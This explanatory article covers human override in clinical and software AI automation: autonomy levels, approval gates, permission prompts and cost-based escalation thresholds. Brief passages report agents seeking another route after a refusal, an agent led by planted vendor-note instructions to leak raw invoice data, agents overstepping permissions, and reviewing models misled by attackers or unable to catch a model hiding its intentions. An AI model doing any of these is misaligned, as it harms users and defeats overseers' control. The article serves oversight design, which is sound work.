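# Human override in clinical and operational AI automation: design, audit and the cost in speed

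## What a human override is, and where people stand in an automated workflow

A human override occurs when a person replaces, reverses or blocks what an automated system has recommended, decided or done. Plant operators and pilots could do this long before anyone applied machine learning to medicine. Overrides matter in health care now because hospitals and insurers let AI systems prepare prescriptions, sort scans, answer patients and decide claims, and a mistake in any of these tasks can reach a patient before anyone has checked it.

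Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people often propose human oversight as the safeguard against such mistakes but typically don't specify what it should consist of. They define it as people monitoring the system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. An override is a form of intervention, and it depends on monitoring. A person needs enough understanding to see when to act, and enough control over the system to do so.

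### One renewal, five ways to respond

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system handles 120 prescription-renewal requests an hour (Utah has a real pilot of AI renewals). Patients on long-term medicines send the requests through an app. The system reads each patient's record, checks the dose and the latest test results, and produces an answer. The one clinician on duty needs two minutes to review a case, so she can review 30 an hour, a quarter of what arrives. The clinic would need four clinicians to review every request.

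Suppose a clinic receives a request for another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine that can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. The system prepares the order. If the clinician reads the record, agrees and releases the order unchanged, she approves it. Approval is not an override, because the system's output takes effect as prepared, and it means little unless she could also have refused. She might instead edit the order, cutting it to 30 days and adding a blood test. If she finds a hospital letter reporting high potassium, she might veto the renewal, and the clinic sends no order.

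Suppose the system had already sent the order to the pharmacy when she opened that letter. She can still cancel it. If the pharmacy has not dispensed the tablets, cancelling puts nearly everything back as it was. If the patient has been taking them for a week, cancelling prevents further harm but undoes none of the harm so far, and the patient needs a phone call and an urgent blood test. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) ask four questions about AI that moves physical equipment, such as surgical or patient-handling machines: whether people can detect a failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences stay bounded. The same questions apply to prescriptions. Once someone notices a mistaken renewal, it is easy to interrupt at the pharmacy counter but hard to reverse after the patient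 has taken the tablets for a week.

Stopping applies to the whole system rather than a single case. If the clinician finds three orders in a row that ignore hospital letters, vetoing the third won't prevent the same error in the next one. She needs a way to halt all renewals, or at least those for one class of medicine, until someone, often not the clinician herself, has found the fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches the system over many cases and retrains or redesigns it.

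A clinician may have all five options on her screen and still not be in a position to use them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. One of its examples is Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external group advising Ofqual had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

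Hospital staff also use "overriding" to mean bypassing an automated safety block, which is a different act. Suppose the clinician approves a lisinopril renewal, but the prescribing software holds the order because the patient also takes spironolactone, another medicine that raises potassium. She knows that a cardiologist chose the combination for heart failure and checks the patient's blood regularly, so she overrides the block and the order goes out. She has removed a barrier that the clinic installed to restrain whoever places the order, herself included, whereas rejecting an AI recommendation means replacing the system's recommendation with her own judgement. Such blocks derive from the engineering interlock, which Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, lists among the ways a machine can counteract human error.

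Mistakes in the two kinds of override also have different consequences. Wrongly rejecting a renewal leaves a patient short of a medicine, while wrongly overriding the block can give the patient a dangerous combination of drugs. A clinic that counts both in one override rate will therefore learn little about either.

### In, on and out of the loop

The value of these powers depends on when the person can use them. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review. In the renewal clinic, having a human in the loop for every request requires four clinicians. With only one, the queue grows by 90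 requests an hour. With a human on the loop, all 120 orders go out and the one clinician checks as many as she can.

Sources use these labels inconsistently. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), attributes the variety of terms partly to the lack of a standard, and reports a taxonomy that adds humans over, under and along the loop. In that taxonomy, a human "over the loop" has power over the system's goals and constraints. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses the same phrase for a nurse who must approve or override a model's assessment of whether a patient is eligible for emergency care before anyone acts on it. AMIA would call that arrangement "in the loop".

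The meaning of "on the loop" also varies. The online guide *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* applies it to a person who reviews logs after the fact. A clinician who watches renewals live may cancel a bad one before the pharmacy fills it, but one who opens the log after an eight-hour day finds 960 orders that have already gone out. A hospital can learn very little from a vendor's use of the label alone, so it has to ask whether the person can still prevent the action and how long that person has to do it.

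### From ten levels to five

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation for grading these arrangements. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. Two adjacent levels in the middle matter most for override. At the lower one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

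Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a single number is too coarse to describe a system's automation. They split a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, each of which can have its own level of automation. The renewal system, for example, might do all the reading and analysis by itself but be unable to send anything. They also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply taking over part of it.

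Medicine has no agreed set of levels. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study with professionals in cardiac care, contrasts it with aviation, where the levels are clearly defined. The most useful proposal so far for questions of override is in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, where Liu and Liu (2026), who also wrote on physical AI, set out five levels. The renewal clinic shows how they differ.

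| Level | Name | What the system does with a renewal | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the current dose and last potassium result | Decides and writes the order |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewing for 90 days | Decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the complete order and holds it | Releases, edits or refuses it |
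| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the order itself if the case falls within set limits | Monitors, and takes the cases outside the limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts treatment over months as readings arrive | Supervises the course of treatment |

Two of the boundaries matter most. The first is between A1 and A2, where the system starts to prepare actions that a computer can execute, and Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization before release". A person decides at both levels, but at A1 the clinician has to write the order, which forces her to look at the medicine, the dose and the duration. At A2 she can approve the order with one click, so any checking has to happen some other way.

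At A3, unlike A2, the system can act without anyone authorising that case at that time. If the clinician goes to lunch without responding, the orders wait at A2 but go out at A3. A popular compromise is to release an order after ten minutes unless someone objects. This may look like an approval step, but it belongs at A3 because the order goes out without anyone authorising it.

The level in this scheme depends on who can execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. The scheme also describes how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the action reaches and how freely the system can adapt its scope. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They also call for independent evaluation of whether different people would classify the same system the same way, so for now the scale is a proposal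 and not a measuring instrument. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes a rival scale with only three levels, which goes straight from a clinician reviewing outputs before clinical action to a system running whole workflows with minimal oversight. A system that only sends routine renewals within narrow limits fits neither of those two levels well, though a clinic is likely to try that kind of system first.

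### Three hard cases

A clinician's signature on an unread order does not meet the requirements of A2, even though the system prepared the order and held it until a person released it. A2 requires authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case, and this signature is not informed. Only the system has assessed the order, as at A3, but the clinic has none of the written limits that a deliberate move to A3 would require.

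EDPS takes a similar view on data protection grounds. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some authors call "quasi-automation". Its example is a risk-scoring tool at Durham Constabulary, an English police force, where officers made the final decision on suspects but often followed the score. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, EDPS wants the organisation to presume the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

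Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a deployment workflow, so one careless signature seems to breach an A2 process without changing its classification. But the classification changes when the process routinely produces such signatures. If the clinic expects its one clinician to sign all 120 renewals an hour, she has 30 seconds for a review that takes two minutes. The clinic has then made informed authorisation impossible and is running an A3 process labelled as A2. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, can have the same result even when staff have time for the review.

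A tool that works alone on some patients and only assists on others is also hard to classify, because the product as a whole has no single level. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose this design, which they call "autonomous decision support", in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. Each level applies to a task-action pair, meaning one task together with one action the system may take on it. In the clinic, sending an unchanged lisinopril renewal to the pharmacy might be A3, while the same software prepares opioid renewals at A2 and only comments on requests for a higher dose, at A1. A hospital that approves "the renewal AI" as a whole has not yet decided what the software may do. It also has to monitor how cases are sorted, because a system that chooses which cases to handle alone is already exercising delegated authority.

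People can make the opposite mistake with administrative work, which may seem too dull to classify. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. The agent interprets clinical data, matches it to the insurer's criteria and submits a determination on the institution's behalf, with no clinician reviewing the case. Although it has no contact with patients and writes no prescriptions, it is at least A3 because it acts without case-by-case authorisation, and an error reaches another organisation's system before anyone looks. The guide treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable. By that measure, a wrong submission to an insurer may be harder for a clinic to correct than a wrong prescription renewal that the pharmacy has not yet filled.

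### What automation leaves for people to do

All of these schemes assign the person a place. Whether anyone can do the job is an older question, and Bainbridge's short paper on process plants and flight decks is the classic treatment of it. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable tries to replace the operator with automation, but still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are monitoring the automatic system, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it fails.

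Automation makes it harder for a person to take over. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. An operator also needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this. Because operators are called to take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual, but automation has given them less practice.

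Monitoring is also unreliable. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that if the organisation installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen. People can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge called the human monitor's task impossible.

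Not all of this applies to a clinic. A patient's record doesn't change while the clinician reads it, and a renewal can usually wait an hour, which a reactor cannot. At A2, she also keeps her skills in practice because she works through every case. The argument applies more strongly at A3, where she sees only the exceptions. She no longer does the routine cases that taught her what an exception looks like, and the orders she monitors are nearly all correct. Bainbridge's remark about the log also closely describes a clinician signing orders without reading them.

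Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. On this argument, a clinic that moves its renewals to A3 to save the time of three clinicians would have to use some of that time to keep up the fourth clinician's skills.

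## Approval gates: holding an action until a person releases it

Level A2 depends on an approval gate, a point in the workflow that holds an action, here a finished order, until a person releases it. The clinician may see only a single button, but the order moves through several states, and for each one the clinic has to decide who may act and what the software records. A workable version for the lisinopril renewal follows.

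| State | What happens to the order | Who may act | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The system writes the complete order | The system | The exact order, the data behind it and their dates |
| Held | The order waits inside the clinic | The clinician on duty or a named deputy | When the wait began, why the case needs a person, who opened it |
| Approved, edited or refused | The clinician decides | The same clinician, under her own login | Her decision, any change she made and her reason |
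| Executed | The system sends the released order, once | The system | What went out, when, and the pharmacy's reply |
| Logged | The clinic keeps the whole history | Auditors may read it, and nobody may rewrite it | All of the above, in order |

The log for an approval gate must start when the system proposes an action, because an auditor who sees only the final signature can't tell what the clinician had in front of her when she signed. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a gate with such a log for the medication instructions that patients receive after a consultation. The log records the signal that triggered the review, the passage at fault and the kind of reviewer who must resolve it. For example, a clinical reviewer checks the dose, while an accessibility reviewer checks whether a patient with a cognitive disability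 will understand the wording. They have built the pipeline but report no trial with users.

An approval gate has to fit the reply states that prescribing networks already use. US pharmacies send renewal requests to prescribers electronically, and Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, the documentation for one such service, lists five replies: approved, approved with changes, denied, replaced and pending. Surescripts reserves "approved with changes" for a different number of refills, so a clinician who wants to cut lisinopril from 90 days to 30 has to send a replacement prescription. According to developer documentation from Health Samurai, a health-software vendor, a prescriber who has answered "pending" cannot later approve or deny the same request and must wait for the pharmacy to send another. A gate that automatically replied "pending" to gain time would therefore prevent the clinician from approving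 or denying that request.

The gate also has to stop an agent from working around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that AI agents by design look for another path after a user denies a request. In the clinic, an agent refused a 90-day renewal could submit a 60-day one instead. The gate should therefore block any order with the same purpose until a person reopens the case.

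### Where the gate sits, and what silence means

The gate belongs just before the last point at which the clinic can still take the action back. HL7's *Order Sign*, part of a widely used standard for connecting decision support to health records, defines such a point by triggering a check when a clinician is ready to sign. The dose, quantity and route are already filled in, but the order is still a draft. With an earlier gate, the clinician would be approving an unfinished order that the system could still change, while with a later one the pharmacy would already have the order. In a conversation with a patient, that point comes sooner, because nobody can take back a suggestion of cancer once the patient has read it.

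Every gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Releasing the order on silence turns A2 into A3, as the ten-minute compromise showed. Treating silence as refusal preserves the gate and suits work that can safely stop. Stopping a program, for example, usually does little harm. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its coding agent, describes software that ends the run if the agent's actions are blocked repeatedly and there is no person to ask.

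Letting a patient run out of blood-pressure tablets is more harmful than stopping a program, and for some medicines an abrupt gap is more dangerous than another month on the old dose. When the deadline passes, the clinic should probably keep the order on hold and send the request to a second clinician, rather than release or refuse it automatically. The deadline should depend on how many days of tablets the patient has left, which the pharmacy's request may not show.

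### What the reviewer sees, and how hard it is to refuse

A reviewer can judge only what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a permission prompt for running a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the evidence shown to reviewers matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions apiece,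 half of them on unsafe requests.

Reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but gave their combined consequence in one statement, with links to the events behind it. Reviewers who saw this screen approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. The median decision time was 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the fourth screen, while approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

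Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. The adjusted benefit of rearranging them was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval included no effect. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers did equally badly with the log and the fourth screen, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be in a clinic, where a reviewer who rarely meets one may check less carefully. Still, a benefit in the same direction is plausible for prescribing. A screen that puts "renews lisinopril" next to "hospital letter, 3 March: high potassium" saves the clinician from having to connect the two facts herself, provided she can open the letter and check it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself produce automation bias.

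The effort each answer takes also matters. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a typed explanation, a tired clinician has a reason to approve. In Health Samurai's renewal software, by contrast, denial takes the fewest steps. Editing usually takes the most effort, but how much depends on the tool. *Editing with AI* (2025) timed doctors answering patients' questions. They averaged 52.0 seconds when writing from scratch, 27.9 seconds when editing an AI draft directly, and 46.4 seconds when they had to tell the AI what to change, though times varied widely from answer to answer. A clinic that offers only the last method loses most of the time saved and makes it tempting to approve a mediocre draft.

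### Edits, and records that change while the order waits

A clinician editing an order may introduce an error, such as typing 100 mg instead of 10 mg, and nobody has checked the new version. After any edit, the software should rerun its dose and interaction checks, show the clinician the final version and send only that version. Hossain and colleagues build this into their design by tying each approval to the exact action, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes after review.

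The patient's condition can also change between approval and sending. Suppose the clinician approves the renewal at 9:10, but the link to the pharmacy is down until the afternoon. At 11:00 the laboratory posts a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L, well above the normal range. Her approval was sound, but it covered only the record as it stood at 9:10. The gate should check the record for changes immediately before sending the order and return the order to "held" if a new test result, allergy, medicine or hospital admission bears on it. A new phone number shouldn't hold the order, because if changes like that did, few orders would be sent.

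Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check on commands that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes. Before such a command runs, the check looks at the current state of the files instead of relying on what the agent last saw.

### A gate between an AI interview and a diagnosis

Google researchers tested a clinical gate in detail, although with actors in place of patients, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text, and a physician reviews the case whenever she is free. Earlier services needed a doctor available at short notice. At the health company Alan, for instance, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes.

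This approval gate works only if the AI system, g-AMIE, gives no individual medical advice during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to the patient. One AI agent conducts the conversation. A second screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, making at most three attempts per turn. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not provide a diagnosis. A third agent then writes a standard clinical note, covering the patient's account, the objective findings, the assessment and the plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

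The physician opens the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side in a "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. She can edit the note and the message but not the transcript. She then either signs off the message or sends a prewritten one asking for a follow-up consultation, so declining to release the advice takes no extra writing.

The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote the same kind of notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

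| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

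The system clearly did better than both groups of clinicians on diagnosis and overall quality, but it is much less clear that the gate contributed. In 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the reviewing physician's edits did not improve the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. Independent raters judged that physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean as one explanation, since the best drafts have the most room to get worse. They also had not trained the reviewers for the task. Editing did improve the follow-up plans, and the reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had invented. On this evidence, the gate kept a physician responsible and removed some errors, but most of the quality came from the draft.

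Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study, so this comparison is weaker than those within the trial. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Physicians found reviewing demanding.

Using actors lets the researchers know the right diagnosis, give all three groups the same case, and have an actor press for a diagnosis to test whether the ban holds. But an actor's condition does not worsen while the case waits in a queue, and a wrong message harms nobody. The 60 constructed cases also do not show how often dangerous drafts would occur in a real clinic, or how carefully a physician would read her fortieth case of the day. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job designed around the AI, and Vedadi and colleagues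 caution against reading the results as a ranking of the professions.

### The first study with real patients

A newer study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested live supervision without an approval gate. In Boston, 100 patients chatted with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, and AMIE told them about possible diagnoses without anyone releasing the text first. A physician was on the loop, in this report's terms. She watched each chat live, could stop it for one of four reasons, including potential clinical harm, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient.

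The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. They made remarks to three patients, including one to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the data are consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

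In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the treating clinicians at that clinic reported having had no chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before the visit. If the advice had needed their approval, those cases would have been waiting, or someone would have signed them unread. One patient's symptoms had gone by the time of the appointment, so a plan approved on the day of the chat would have been out of date by then.

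### Permission prompts in software agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, ask for the same kind of approval many times a day. By default, they stop and ask before running a command that could do damage. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. In *KnowBench* (2026), a developer reports that clinicians signed about 98% of the content of its AI-written clinical notes without changing the substance. That could happen whether clinicians read good drafts carefully or signed them unread. The amount of editing doesn't show how much checking took place. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only 8.3% of the AI's text across 24 cases, yet their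 reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations by planting one clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting their own files might do better, because the testers were working on a mock project where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting a product that replaces the prompts. These caveats do less to explain the decline within a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports the same pattern from interviews, with practitioners clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

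People do reject proposals when the question is worth their attention. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but they show that the users were reading the plans.

Frequent prompts also drive people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands through automatically. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a milder version, in which users of its coding agent, Codex, can approve a type of action for the whole session, so the most convenient option is also the one that permits the most.

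Developers have responded by reserving approval prompts for fewer actions. One method is a sandbox, a closed area of the computer where the agent can work but cannot reach the network or other files. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, a figure quoted in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Another method is to have a second AI model judge the actions that leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

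The reviewing model approved 99% of actions, a higher rate than that of the human users who seemed to be clicking without reading. A high approval rate therefore does not prove carelessness, and a good reviewer can be distinguished from a bad one only by testing both with known dangerous actions. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the planted commands that most testers had approved, but in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead their reviewing model, and say it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

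Actions that no person now sees have in effect moved from A2 to A3 on the scale that Liu and Liu propose. This change is easiest to justify where people can easily undo mistakes. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking, because the programmer can inspect and restore earlier versions. A clinic can treat draft notes the same way, but not medication, because a patient cannot untake a dose. Approving plans may transfer better to clinics. A clinician could authorise a year of lisinopril renewals in one considered decision, provided that the patient's potassium stays within limits and no hospital letter arrives. The clinician would then see the patient's request again only if one of those conditions failed.

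## Escalation rules: deciding which cases reach a person

An escalation rule decides which cases the system hands to a person instead of completing itself. The conditions on a year-long approval are one example. The clinician in the renewal clinic has time for only a quarter of the requests, so a rule has to pick that quarter before she sees any of them. If the rule lets a dangerous request through, she never opens it, so her care and skill make no difference.

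### Four triggers, and a case that each one misses

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule. The clinic might escalate every opioid order, every patient over 80 and every record without a potassium result from the past year. Such rules don't depend on the system's estimate of its own reliability, and an auditor can check them by reading them. But they catch only the cases somebody anticipated. Suppose a 55-year-old on lisinopril has a recent, normal potassium result. A hospital has written to the clinic to stop the drug after facial swelling, but the letter arrived as a scanned image that the software can't read. No rule applies, so the order goes out without anyone reviewing it.

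A second trigger is uncertainty. The system estimates the chance that its output is wrong and escalates the case when that chance is too high. This works well when the record contains a visible conflict, such as two different doses of the same medicine. It fails when the laboratory has filed another patient's normal potassium result in this patient's record, because nothing the system can read contradicts the result.

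The clinic can also escalate by the severity of the possible harm, for example by sending every renewal of warfarin, a blood thinner, to the clinician however confident the system is. A severity rating based on the medicine alone misses a request for heartburn tablets in which the patient mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for reports of side effects in clinical trials, where software processes the non-serious reports and flags any that raise doubts about seriousness or cause. If the software confidently misclassifies a serious event as minor, the report is still processed automatically.

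Finally, the patient can ask for a person. Patients know things that the record lacks, such as dizziness since the last change of dose. But high potassium often causes no symptoms, so a patient in danger may see no reason to ask. The software also has to recognise the request. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses signals in the conversation to identify a possible handoff. A fixed policy then determines whether it happens, using counts kept over several turns, so no single keyword triggers it. That probably prevents some needless transfers, but a clinic should grant a plain request for a person the first time, since a patient who has to repeat it may give up.

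A clinic needs all four triggers because they miss different cases, although each one lengthens the clinician's queue. Uncertainty and severity belong in one calculation because a 1% chance of a fatal error matters more than a 20% chance of a trivial one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the system's order is wrong, and E the average loss when a wrong order takes effect. If the clinic sends the order without review, the expected loss is pE.

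A review costs r whatever it finds. The reviewer detects and corrects a share q of wrong outputs, known as her catch rate, so an error still gets through with probability p(1 − q). She also overturns a share f of correct outputs, and each of those mistakes costs F. The expected cost with review is therefore:

r + p(1 − q)E + (1 − p)fF

The clinic should escalate when pE is larger than this. Subtracting p(1 − q)E from both sides leaves pqE > r + (1 − p)fF, and collecting the terms in p gives:

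p > (r + fF) / (qE + fF)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the level of risk above which a review is worthwhile. The numerator is the loss from reviewing a correct output, meaning the reviewer's time plus the risk that she spoils a good order. The denominator is that loss plus the net saving from reviewing a wrong output.

Suppose approving a wrong lisinopril renewal costs 1,000, overturning a correct one costs 100 and a review costs 10. A perfect reviewer catches every error and overturns no correct renewals, so review is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct renewals, the threshold is 15/605, or about 2.5%.

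These costs are invented, and a clinic may struggle to agree on its own figures, but only the ratios between the costs matter. The table varies the cost of an error and keeps the other costs the same.

| Medicine | Cost of a wrong renewal | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with the weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisturising cream | 100 | 10% | 23% |
| Lisinopril | 1,000 | 1% | 2.5% |
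| Warfarin | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The threshold also depends on what the system proposes to do. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. They set the penalty for missing a warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a forecast of "safe" needs review once its risk of error passes 1%, while a forecast of "too warm" needs it only above 33.3%. A clinic likewise needs separate thresholds for proposals to renew and proposals to refuse, which is another reason to set authority by task-action pair.

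### Why a weaker reviewer should see fewer cases

A lisinopril renewal with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 20 if it is sent unreviewed. A perfect reviewer reduces that to 10, but the weaker reviewer raises it to 22.9: 10 for her time, 8 for errors she misses and 4.9 for correct orders she overturns. The clinic does better to send this order unreviewed and save her time for riskier ones.

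The order may still be unsafe. With the weaker reviewer, renewals with a risk between 1% and 2.5% go out unread, and above 2.5% she still misses four in ten errors. A renewal with a 10% risk has an expected cost of 10 after a perfect review and 54.5 after hers. The formula picks the option with the lower expected cost, but a hospital may find both options unacceptable. It could then improve the reviewer's screen, add a second reviewer, or have clinicians write those orders themselves again.

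*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for software that reads financial documents. The organisation sets its limits on error and workload in advance. If no threshold meets all of them, the system does not qualify to work alone, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The paper also recommends measuring how often reviewers accept the system's errors and how often they "correct" outputs that were right, which gives q and f. It is theoretical and measures neither.

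Much of the mathematical work skips that step. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, assumes that reviewers are always right, which it calls a deliberate simplification. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers fell well short of perfect accuracy, even with the best screen. A clinic that adopts a threshold based on perfect reviewers will send its clinician many cases that are not worth her review.

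Judging reviewers by accuracy alone can also mislead a hospital in the other direction, leading it to abolish a review that prevents serious harm. Suppose the weaker reviewer checks 1,000 renewals that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors but overturns about 48 correct orders, so total errors rise from 50 to about 68. The review is still worthwhile, because a wrong renewal does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overturned one. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that escalation raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the escalated cases. In their river test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time.

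### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of answering, and showed how the error rate falls as rejections rise. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection always carries a loss of c, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system needs more than 80% confidence to answer. The perfect-reviewer threshold for lisinopril is Chow's rule with c = 10/1,000.

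Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, as though the human decision-maker taking over were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which generalizes Chow's rule by replacing the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's actual performance on the case at hand.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but often fails on the rare kind without pigment. With a fixed penalty for deferring, the model passes those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should defer more readily on illnesses the doctor knows well. They apply the same reasoning to bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on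 that group. A real clinic could also send the patient to a specialist.

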